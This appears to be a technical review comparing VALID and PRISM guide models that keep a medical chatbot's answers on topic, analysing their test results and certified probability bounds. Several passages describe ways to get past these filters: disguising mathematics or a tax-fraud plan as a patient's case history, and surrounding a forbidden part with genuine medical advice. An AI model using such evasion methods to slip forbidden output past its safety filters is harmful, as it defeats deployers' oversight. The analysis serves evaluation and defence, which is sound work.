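Deployers cannot collect examples of everything users might ask for, so a guide has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Emde and colleagues trained their guides only on permitted text, while Zhang and colleagues also trained their PRISM guides on about 20,000 out-of-domain answers. The two approaches lead to different expectations about answers on new subjects, off-topic answers in medical language, and false medical answers.

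Emde and colleagues argue that a guide trained from scratch gives out-of-domain text a low likelihood because it hasn't been trained on such text. If so, a new subject should make no difference to it. It has been trained on neither football nor tax, so it should give text about either a low likelihood. A retrained guide seems more vulnerable to new subjects. It starts out giving almost all text a high likelihood, then learns to give low scores to text that resembles its negative examples. On a subject those examples don't cover, it might still give text the high likelihood it learned in pretraining.

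Zhang and colleagues expect the from-scratch guide to do worse. If it relies on style and terminology, off-topic text that borrows the terminology should get past it. A pretrained guide represents meaning better, which should help it generalize from its negative examples to new cases.

### Unfamiliar chat logs

Zhang and colleagues tested the guides on new material, using the LMSYS-Chat and WildChat conversations on which the untuned guide had done very badly. None of the guides had been trained on either collection.

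| Guide | LMSYS-Chat, AUC | LMSYS-Chat, F1 | WildChat, AUC | WildChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 0.973 | 0.918 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.991 | 0.961 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

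The from-scratch guides scored slightly higher on the new material than on L's answers to the familiar prompts, where their AUCs were 0.964 and 0.959. The retrained guides scored close to their earlier results, with no sign that they had fallen back on what they learned in pretraining.

PRISM clearly leads on LMSYS-Chat, where the released from-scratch guide ranked a chat answer below a medical one in 3% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for PRISM-BC. On WildChat the lead is small, and the from-scratch guide with 200,000 pairs beat PRISM-DPO on both measures, although Zhang and colleagues write that the PRISM variants consistently outperform VALID.

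The WildChat chats may also be less unfamiliar than they seem, because their replies come from GPT models and about a third of PRISM's negative examples are ChatGPT replies. A retrained guide could recognise the phrasing and layout of a chatbot's reply without learning anything about its subject. A harder test would use off-topic answers whose subject and style are both missing from the negative examples.

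### Mathematics

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the released from-scratch guide often accepted answers about mathematics, so they added the 900 mathematics questions to their tests. The F1 scores are consistent with a comparison against 1,000 medical answers.

| Guide | Medical answers refused | Mathematics refused | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 5.6% | 95.7% | 0.988 | 0.948 |
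| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 6.4% | 94.3% | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| PRISM-GA | 0% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.1% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.4% | 99.7% | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.999 |

The retrained guides did almost perfectly, but the test favours them. It targets a known weakness of the from-scratch guide, and the paper describes no similar search for subjects that PRISM accepts by mistake. The retrained guides had also probably seen mathematics in training, because their negative examples came from general chat collections with only the medical entries removed.

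Even so, the from-scratch guides caught about 95% of the mathematics, roughly the same share as they caught of familiar text. More medical training data made little difference. The guide trained on 5,000 pairs had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.982 for the one trained on 200,000.

### Mathematics in a medical story

The gap widened when Zhang and colleagues used the 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories. The last column below shows F1 recalculated for equal numbers of medical answers and disguised problems.

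| Guide | Medical answers refused | Disguised problems refused | AUC | F1 | F1, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 28.3% | 88% | 0.876 | 0.374 | 0.81 |
| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 17.1% | 86% | 0.914 | 0.482 | 0.85 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.6% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.971 | 1.00 |
| PRISM-NPO | 2.5% | 99% | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.98 |
| PRISM-DPO | 4.3% | 99% | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.97 |
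| PRISM-BC | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The paper gives PRISM-GA's false rejection rate as 6%, but its F1 of 0.971 requires a rate of about 0.6%, so the 6% is probably an error.

The F1 scores of the from-scratch guides look disastrous mainly because the test had ten medical answers for every disguised problem. The formula is

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + w),

where c is the number of disguised problems caught, m the number missed and w the number of medical answers wrongly refused. The guide with 200,000 pairs caught 86 problems, missed 14 and refused 171 medical answers, so its F1 is 172/357, or 0.48. With 1,000 disguised problems and the same error rates, it would be 0.85.

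AUC doesn't depend on the mix, and it still differs greatly between the from-scratch and retrained guides. The five from-scratch guides, trained on 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, scored from 0.876 to 0.922, and all four retrained guides scored at least 0.996. Small differences mean little with only 100 problems, because a guide that catches all 100 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

At the thresholds Zhang and colleagues used, the from-scratch guides refused 86% to 98% of the disguised mathematics problems. This conflicts with their conclusion that the disguise easily gets past these guides, which could waste resources on solving mathematics. At the same thresholds, the guides would also have refused 17% to 32% of medical users' answers.

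These rates depend on thresholds that seem to have been set separately for each test. For the guide with 200,000 pairs, k was 4.8 on familiar reference answers, 4.3 on plain mathematics and 3.6 in this test. A deployer has to choose k before seeing the attack. With k at 4.8, the filter would refuse far fewer medical answers but let more of the disguised problems through, though the paper doesn't report how many.

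### Why medical vocabulary misleads a specialist guide

A guide model trained from scratch gives a high likelihood to words familiar from its training data, such as "patient", "infusion" and "milligrams", regardless of the sentence's purpose. VALID averages the log ratio over all tokens, so familiar words can offset unfamiliar ones.

In the worked example, in-domain tokens had a log ratio of 1 bit and out-of-domain tokens 3.32 bits, with k = 2. If an answer has 80 tokens of medical story and 20 of arithmetic, the average is 1.46 bits, so the filter releases it. The filter refuses an answer only if more than 43% of its tokens are out-of-domain.

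More medical text doesn't correct this, because it only makes the guide more confident about medical words, but training on negative examples can. A classifier trained on them gives the whole answer a single score, so a few tokens that reveal the domain can decide it. A guide retrained on them by gradient ascent scores the answer from left to right, and after an early sign of arithmetic it can give all the later tokens a low likelihood. This would explain the results, but no one has published the token-by-token scores needed to confirm it.

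Some disguised problems are arguably on-topic. A nurse might reasonably ask a medical chatbot to work out a dose, and a deployer who wants to allow this would count a refusal as the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also describe these items as questions and do not explain who wrote the answers, which the guide would score in use. An answer might drop most of the story and keep the arithmetic, which would make it easier to catch.

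### False medical answers

The retrained guides were also tested on false medical answers, where the untuned guide had performed better than both from-scratch guides. Zhang and colleagues report no false rejection rates for this test.

| Guide | AUC | F1 | Median constriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 0.737 | 0.585 | 0.05 |
| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 0.801 | 0.637 | 2.1 |
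| PRISM-GA | 0.835 | 0.719 | 4.3 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.852 | 0.703 | 3.9 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.860 | 0.717 | 6.0 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.924 | 0.799 | 6.1 |

The three retrained guides that still use likelihood scored about the same as the untuned guide, which had an AUC of 0.841. Their lead over the from-scratch guides therefore seems to come from pretraining, and contrastive training added little. This is the best evidence in the paper that pretrained knowledge helps a guide. More permitted text helped the from-scratch guides here too, raising the AUC from 0.737 to 0.801, though the two guides also differ in how they were trained.

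The constriction figures for false medical answers are much smaller than those for other subjects, so all these guides score false medicine much closer to real medicine than to a subject like football. PRISM-GA had a median of 14,997 on familiar out-of-domain answers and 4.3 on false medical answers. If these medians are logarithms, like the paper's others, the typical false answer scored barely above the threshold. For the guide with 20,000 pairs, the median was almost exactly at the threshold, so the filter would have refused about half of the false answers.

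PRISM-BC did clearly better than the rest, but it may have detected a Llama model's writing style instead of the errors. A Llama model wrote the false answers, while the true ones presumably came from the dataset. A Llama model also wrote about a third of PRISM's negative examples, so the classifier could have learned to reject that style. That would fit its earlier rejections of L's own medical answers.

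In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how strongly machine authorship can affect a detector. They had a language model paraphrase 500 permitted banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. A detector that measured distance from the original requests separated the paraphrases with an AUC of 1.00 and refused all of them.

Style can't be the whole explanation for PRISM's results, however. PRISM-GA learned from the same Llama-written examples and gained nothing over the untuned guide.

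### Whether a false answer is off-topic

The two groups define the forbidden set differently. Emde and colleagues place it entirely outside the target domain. For a health bot, that domain might be all sentences that could meaningfully occur in answers to health questions. This includes false claims about drugs, so they can't be in the forbidden set. Zhang and colleagues allow the set to contain any harmful, unsafe or inappropriate output, and argue that a guide should reject factually wrong answers.

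Under the narrower definition, a perfect topic filter would treat true and false medical answers alike and score 0.5 on this test, so the from-scratch guides' low scores would not count against them. Emde and colleagues likewise describe VALID as probably incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it".

The broader definition is closer to what a health service needs, since a wrong dose can do more harm than a remark about football. But it makes the guide's task much harder, because a model with 1 billion parameters has to find errors in the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model without seeing the question. Even PRISM-BC ranked a true answer as more suspicious than a false one in about 8% of pairs. A deployer who wants to limit false answers would do better to check them against medical sources and use the guide to check that they are on topic.

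### Tests by other groups

No other group seems to have repeated these tests with VALID or PRISM guides. The most similar tests from 2026 use other kinds of detector, most of which examine the user's request instead of the answer.

Li and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one kind of outside text can recognise another. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations and compared them with distance measures fitted only to permitted text. In every case, they set the threshold using permitted text alone.

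| Permitted text | Outside text in training | Outside text in the test | Classifier, AUC | Classifier, share caught | Distance measures, AUC | Distance measures, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99–1.00 | 98–100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Short factual questions | Sentence pairs, many genres | 0.75 | 40% | 0.80–0.84 | 0% |

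In the newsgroup test, the measures based only on permitted text ranked the new material better than the classifier did, but caught none of it at the chosen threshold. The classifier caught 40%, though this varied widely between runs. Training a detector on one narrow set of outside examples doesn't guarantee that it will detect others.

PRISM's three sources are much broader, which may be why it did so well on the chat logs. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) found that when developers train the chatbot itself to refuse, ordinary fine-tuning works best if the off-topic examples are varied, while circuit breakers do well if the examples vary little. Zhang and colleagues don't report how PRISM performs with fewer or narrower sources.

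The PRISM tests also left out neighbouring subjects. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, retested the likelihood ratio between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy. With newsgroup posts as the permitted domain, the ratio's AUC was above 0.99 against distant datasets. When one category of news was permitted and the others were not, its AUC fell to between 0.73 and 0.82. Their own detector, which tracks how features change from layer to layer, scored 0.81 to 0.98 on the news categories but did worse than the ratio on the distant datasets.

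Some of the errors they examined depended on how the domains were defined. Their detector mistook technology stories about company profits for business news, but such stories fit both categories, just as a dosage calculation belongs to both medicine and mathematics. A health bot will get many borderline requests like these, about diets, pets or insurance, and none of the PRISM test sets focuses on them.

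Filters can score much lower on real traffic than in the laboratory. *Fence* (2026) reports a small model trained to detect off-topic requests and tested on 200 real ones, 46 of them off-topic. Its accuracy was 0.76, slightly below the 0.77 that a filter would get by letting everything through. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.66, higher than GPT-5.2's 0.45. The test is small and the filter isn't based on likelihood, but the result is a reason not to expect an AUC of 0.99 in use.

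### Attackers who adapt

All the PRISM tests used fixed sets of text. No one rewrote an answer after the filter refused it, as a real attacker could. Disguise alone has a large effect on chatbots that rely on instructions. In tests by Lei and colleagues, models failed to refuse an average of 12% of plain off-topic questions and 71% of disguised ones.

That result doesn't transfer directly to VALID, whose guide doesn't take the prompt as input. To get past the guide, the attacker must put the disguise in the answer, for example by asking L to write up a calculation as a patient's case history. Against a from-scratch guide, this requires no knowledge of the model, since anyone can guess that medical words will help. The example above suggests that a story making up a little over half of the answer could be enough.

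The best attack on a retrained guide is less obvious, which may be an advantage. But its starting weights and much of its training data are public, so an attacker could train a similar guide and practise on it. A natural attack on PRISM-BC, which gives the whole answer a single score, would be to surround a short forbidden part with long passages of genuine medical advice.

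## Dispute over what the certified bounds guarantee

The VALID theorem limits the probability of one given response, whatever the prompt. Emde et al. and Zhang et al. both use it to support the broader claim that the filtered chatbot will rarely answer outside its domain. That claim also depends on how many forbidden responses exist and on whether the test sample includes those with the loosest limits, and the theorem proves nothing about either.

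### What the proof needs from the guide

VALID never releases a response y of N tokens when L(y|x) exceeds the cap c(y) = 2^(kN) · G(y), so M(y|x) is at most T · c(y) for every prompt x.

The proof by Emde and colleagues requires G(y) to be non-negative and independent of the prompt. It never sums G over different responses, so the scores don't have to sum to 1. They define G as a language model, but the proof doesn't use that fact. A deployer could set the caps by any rule that doesn't depend on the prompt, and the limits would hold as long as the filter applied the same caps.

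A valid certificate is therefore informative only when the false rejection rate accompanies it. With a cap of 10^-300 on every response and a single try, the system has a domain certificate of 10^-300 for any forbidden set. But it also refuses both answers in the worked example, which L writes with a probability of 10^-100.

The filter could decide partly by chance. When L(y|x) is above the cap c(y), it could release y with probability c(y)/L(y|x) instead of always refusing it. The chance that a given try both drafts and releases y would still be at most c(y), so the limit would stay the same. Emde and colleagues suggest that such a rule might separate the domains better, but they leave it to future work.

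### The classifier's score

Zhang and colleagues don't state how the bound uses the score from PRISM-BC, their classifier variant. The raw score s can be negative, so the code has to convert it into a non-negative number. Both e^s and the sigmoid σ(s) would give a valid bound, as would any other positive function of the answer.

The reported figures suggest that the conversion also depends on the answer's length. With one try, the logarithm of the constriction ratio is log L(y|x) − kN − log G(y). On the mathematics questions, PRISM-BC had a threshold k of −1.1 and a median constriction of 1,327. For a 300-token answer with that constriction, log G(y) must be about −1,000 or lower. Training would hardly push a classifier's score that low, because the gradient of its loss has already shrunk to 0.00005 at a score of −10. If the code treats the score s as a log-likelihood per token and multiplies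 it by N, a score of around −4 is enough.

On this reading, the certified limit depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Suppose medical answers score 5, football answers score −5, and k is 0, all in bits per token. A 100-token football answer then has a limit of 2^-500, or about 10^-150. If the deployer multiplies every score by 100, the limit becomes about 10^-15,000, although the filter makes nearly the same decisions. Both limits are valid, but neither estimates how probable the answer is.

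As the scale grows, PRISM-BC comes to give the same all-or-nothing protection as an ordinary classifier that reads only the answer.

### What a normalised guide adds

A certificate is useless if its limit is 1 or more. With one try, this requires G(y) to be at least 2^(−kN). A language model's probabilities for all texts of N tokens add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(kN) of them can have useless certificates. For 100 tokens and k = 2, that is about 10^60 texts. If English takes about 3 bits per token, there are roughly 10^90 plausible texts of that length, so nearly all of them must have a limit below 1.

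A classifier's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total across all texts, so the classifier could give a tight bound for every response in the test sample and no bound for any other text, and the theorem would still hold.

The guides that Zhang and colleagues trained by gradient ascent are still normalised language models, but normalisation helps only when k is low. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about 2^(17N) texts of N tokens. If k is above 17, 2^(kN) exceeds the number of texts, so the total does not rule out a useless limit for any of them.

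The threshold chosen for PRISM-GA on the mathematics questions was 149.2. At that threshold, the filter refuses an answer only if the guide gives it a probability below about 2^-149 per token. A guide that gave all 128,000 tokens the same probability would give each one about 2^-17, and the filter would release any answer. The filter therefore refuses only text that the guide has learned to suppress. This holds whether the threshold is in bits or in natural-logarithm units.

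Such a high threshold may have been unnecessary. Many thresholds would probably have given similar error rates, because the guide separated mathematics from medicine almost perfectly. The Qwen guide trained by gradient ascent used a threshold of only 5.6 in its own test. A deployer should choose the lowest threshold that accepts enough permitted answers, because it gives the tightest limits and refuses more unfamiliar text.

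PRISM-GA's median constriction of 14,997 on familiar out-of-domain answers calls for similar caution, because it measures how far training lowered the probability of text like the negative examples. That probability had to move to other texts, and some of it may have gone to forbidden texts outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues don't report where it went. For a single response, a limit of 10^-20 is far below what any deployer needs, so lowering it by thousands more powers of ten adds no practical protection.

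### The counting problem

A deployer wants to know how likely the chatbot is to give any forbidden answer, but Emde and colleagues say that summing the atomic limits over all forbidden answers is intractable.

A limit of 10^-10 on the probability of each text guarantees little about long answers if the probabilities are not summed. Suppose a user asks for a tax-fraud plan, and L outputs one of 10^30 possible plans with equal probability. Each plan has a probability of 10^-30, far below 10^-10, so L would meet the limit for that prompt without any filter, even though it gives the user a plan every time.

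A plan with 30 places where either of two words would do has 2^30 wordings, which is more than a billion. If the certified bound on each wording's probability is 10^-9, the bounds add up to more than 1, so they don't restrict the total probability.

This affects the ε of about 10^-9 that Emde and colleagues recommend for a busy service that can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year. With 315 million requests a year, that limit allows any given response to appear up to 0.3 times a year on average. A sample of 1,000 responses, each with a limit of 10^-9, could together appear up to 315 times a year on average.

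The deployer can correct this for a finite sample by requiring the individual limits to sum to at most 3 × 10^-9. Most responses have limits far below the largest one, so the sum may not be much larger than ε. The once-a-year figure can therefore hold for the sampled texts, but it doesn't hold for off-topic answers in general, because a user who wants a tax plan can use one worded differently from those in the sample.

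In the test on L's own answers, the filter released some out-of-domain answers even though the limits on typical responses were very low. With the released from-scratch guide, the median constriction was 264, probably in powers of ten, but the filter still released 9.5% of the out-of-domain answers. With PRISM-GA, the median was 8,545 and the filter released 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds for detection, and a stricter threshold would release fewer answers.

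### When the total would be small

For forbidden texts of N tokens, the certified limits add up to

T · 2^(kN) · G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the guide's total probability for all of them. The sum can be tiny if the guide is good enough. Suppose there are 10^90 forbidden texts of 100 tokens, and each has the limit of 10^-140 from the worked example. The total is then at most 10^-50.

In general, the guide's surprisal per token on forbidden text must exceed k plus the number of bits per token needed to pick out one forbidden text. In this example, k is 2 and picking out a text takes 3 bits per token, so the surprisal must exceed 5 bits per token. It is 6.64, because the guide gives the text a probability of 0.01 per token.

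The calculation assumes that no forbidden text gets a much higher likelihood, and a few exceptions could dominate the sum. Checking for them by sampling from the guide isn't feasible, because for 100 tokens the sum is below 1 only if G(F_N) is below about 10^-60, and confirming that would take more than 10^60 samples.

The total probability of forbidden answers would be easier to limit if the threshold didn't grow with length. Emde and colleagues first state their goal as L(y|x) ≤ 2^k · Ω(y), where Ω is the ideal oracle and k is constant. Summed over the forbidden set, this gives a limit of 2^k times the oracle's total probability for that set, and the limit is zero because the oracle gives the set zero probability. If a normalised guide replaced the oracle and the cut-off were 20 bits, the chance of generating any forbidden answer on a single try would be at most about a million times the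 guide's chance of generating one.

VALID loses this property when it multiplies k by the answer's length to avoid refusing long permitted answers. The guarantee on the total then weakens as answers get longer, unless the probability the guide assigns to forbidden text falls fast enough to compensate.

### One response sets the certificate

Because the domain certificate is the largest atomic limit in the test sample, adding responses can raise it but never lower it. The sample therefore gives a lower bound on the true ε for the whole forbidden set.

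If a deployer draws 1,000 responses at random from one source and all their limits are at most ε, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.3% of responses from that source have a limit above ε. An attacker can still look for any exceptions, or for responses unlike anything in the source.

The results for the released from-scratch guide vary greatly with the sample.

| Out-of-domain sample | Certified limit | Medical answers refused |
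|---|---|---|
| SQuAD answers | 10^-5 | 15% |
| Mathematics in a medical story | any limit below 1 | at least 30% |
| LMSYS-Chat conversations | any limit below 1 | more than 50% |

The first row comes from Emde and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues. The LMSYS-Chat certificate wasn't usable, even though the same guide separated those conversations from medical answers with an AUC of 0.970. This is because the certificate depends on the worst response, while detection depends on most of them.

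Only PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC gave a limit below 1 on LMSYS-Chat while refusing fewer than 20% of medical answers. PRISM-GA gave the tightest limits when the deployer could accept a false rejection rate above 5%. Below that rate, only PRISM-BC gave a limit below 1.

PRISM-NPO's results depend on the sample in the same way. On plain mathematics, it reached a certificate of 10^-20 while refusing about 1% of medical answers. In the accuracy test below, it lost more than half of its correct answers at a much looser certificate of 10^-5.

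### The certified-accuracy retest

Zhang and colleagues repeated the certified PubMedQA benchmark with the from-scratch guide that Emde and colleagues had released.

| Guide | No certificate | ε = 10^-5 | ε = 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, original report | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| From scratch, retest | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
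| PRISM-DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The from-scratch guide originally scored slightly higher than PRISM-GA did in the retest, so PRISM-GA's lead depends on whatever changed between the two tests. The medical questions and the guide were the same, and L's unfiltered scores were nearly equal, so the difference most likely comes from the out-of-domain sample used to set k. Emde and colleagues used only SQuAD answers. Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie in their main tests, but they don't specify which sample they used to set ε in this one.

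The change must have been large. In the original test, the filter certified at 10^-10 accepted 65% of the written answers to questions that L got right. In the retest, the filter certified at the weaker bound of 10^-5 accepted 44%, which implies a lower threshold. If the responses that set the two thresholds were the same length, the guide must have assigned the retest response more than 100,000 times the likelihood of the original one.

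The mixed sample could plausibly contain such a response. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some medical entries may remain in the Magpie data. A guide that models medical text well will give these entries a high likelihood. If even one is wrongly labelled as out-of-domain, it could set the threshold for the whole system.

Very short chatbot replies are another possible cause. Both groups removed SQuAD answers shorter than ten tokens, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing the same for ShareGPT or Magpie. Emde and colleagues also excluded ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could be about a city or a disease.

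The drop from 31.8% to 0.4% suggests that a short response set k. Tightening ε from 10^-5 to 10^-10 lowers k by 16.6/N bits, where N is the length in tokens of the response that sets it. That is 0.17 bits for a 100-token response, 1.7 for a ten-token one and 3.3 for a five-token one. A change of 0.17 bits probably wouldn't cut the share of accepted answers from 44% to less than 1%.

PRISM-BC's nearly constant score also fits this explanation better. A wrongly labelled medical answer should have forced PRISM-BC's threshold down too, unless the classifier recognised the answer by its style. A short off-topic reply would be much less of a problem, because the classifier can give even a short text an extremely low score.

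The mixed sample is the best available explanation for the gap, but neither paper identifies the response that set its threshold. If the retest used only SQuAD, the gap must have another cause, such as a difference in the code.

PRISM-GA's scores confirm that the median constriction reveals little about a domain certificate. Its median on familiar answers was 14,997, yet tightening ε by only five powers of ten lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. At least one response in the sample must therefore have had a limit close to ε. PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO had lower medians than the from-scratch guide but kept far more accuracy at ε = 10^-10.

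### Ignorance and suppression

A from-scratch guide never learned to predict forbidden text, whereas a PRISM guide learned to do so in pretraining and was then trained to score it low. This difference doesn't affect the limit for any response that the deployer has scored. It may matter for responses nobody has scored, because a PRISM guide could still predict forbidden text well in contexts that the later training didn't cover.

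Research on chatbots gives some reason for concern. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without texts on a dangerous subject resisted later training on it for much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Models can also later learn what they were ignorant of, as Marosi and Antal showed in 2026 with their filtered Rust model.

Neither study tested a guide model. A chatbot's users can't retrain or query the guide, so relearning matters mainly when the deployer updates the guide. A certificate applies only to the weights it was computed for, so the deployer has to recompute the bounds after every update.

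Users can still influence the answer that the guide scores. An attacker could tell L to begin with medical advice and then continue with a tax plan. A specialist guide, which has not learned from tax text, would still assign the plan a low likelihood. In a retrained guide, the medical opening might restore the high likelihood that tax text had after pretraining. If that likelihood returned to 0.08 per token, 100 tokens of the tax plan would contribute a factor of about 10^-49 to the limit at k = 2, compared with 10^-140 for the specialist. At k = 4, they would provide no limit.

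The closest available test doesn't show this failure. On mathematics problems set in a medical story, the retrained guides, PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC, both reached a certificate of 10^-20 with almost no false rejections, while the from-scratch guide couldn't certify anything without rejecting at least 30% of medical answers. But the test had only 100 problems, and nobody searched for an opening that would undo the suppression.

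Suppression also has an advantage with short responses. To certify a five-token response at 10^-10 with k = 3.6, the guide must assign it a probability of less than 0.0009 per token. An ignorant guide may not assign a common short phrase such a low probability, because its medical training data also contains ordinary English. Training on negative examples can push the probability much lower.

### Certificates based on sampling

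Other researchers avoid the counting problem by limiting the total probability of a bad answer. They run the chatbot many times, have a checker judge each answer, and use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of bad answers. This limit is not guaranteed to hold for every possible prompt.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, studied the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They used Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to estimate a probability from a number of independent trials. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the upper limit is

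1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 harmless answers, the limit is about 0.37%.

This method can't easily certify very rare events. To show that a service handling 315 million requests a year gives at most one harmful answer a year, the deployer would need to sample about 1.2 billion answers, almost four years of the service's traffic, and find none harmful.

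Nazeri and colleagues also developed an algorithm that proves a lower bound on the probability. It treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. It searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful, using differences between the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless answers. When the checker flags a partial answer, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to the total.

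The method assumes that every continuation of a harmful opening is also harmful, so one flagged branch can account for an enormous number of complete answers. If the checker is right, the result is a proven lower limit even when the search misses most harmful branches.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. At a sampling temperature of 1, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave a range of 0 to 0.052 for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved a lower limit of about 4 × 10^-7. A lower limit can show that a model fails a safety requirement but not that it meets one.

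Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a system that checks each claim in an answer as the model writes it and rewrites any claim that a guardrail model flags. Their theorem uses a calibration sample to give an upper limit on risk that holds with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an average risk of zero on those prompts, and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.3%.

The risk in this theorem is 1 minus the guardrail's own score for "safe", so the certificate doesn't account for harmful answers that the guardrail mistakes for safe ones. Statistical bounds of this kind also hold only if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't.

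Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present *Lumos*, a programming language in which an evaluator can describe a distribution of prompts, including hostile ones, and draw independent samples from it. Using these samples, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The result applies only to attacks in the distribution that the evaluator described.

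| Certificate | What it limits | Prompts covered | What decides which answers are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID and PRISM | Probability of each given response | Every prompt | Choice of test responses |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Total probability of a harmful answer | One fixed prompt | A harm checker |
| Kang and colleagues | The guardrail's risk score | Prompts like the calibration sample | The guardrail model |
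| Chaudhary and colleagues | Total probability of an undesirable answer | A specified distribution | A rule or checker |

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that black-box statistical certification provides "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". Unlike their guarantee, VALID's holds for every prompt, but it covers much less of what the chatbot might say, so neither guarantee implies the other.

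A deployer can use both on the same system by sampling answers after the VALID filter. If the test on L's own answers had 1,000 out-of-domain prompts, the published detection results give a rough 95% interval for the share that received an answer of 1.5% to 3.6% with PRISM-GA and 7.8% to 11.5% with the released from-scratch guide. These intervals cover every wording of an off-topic answer, but only for prompts like those in SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie.
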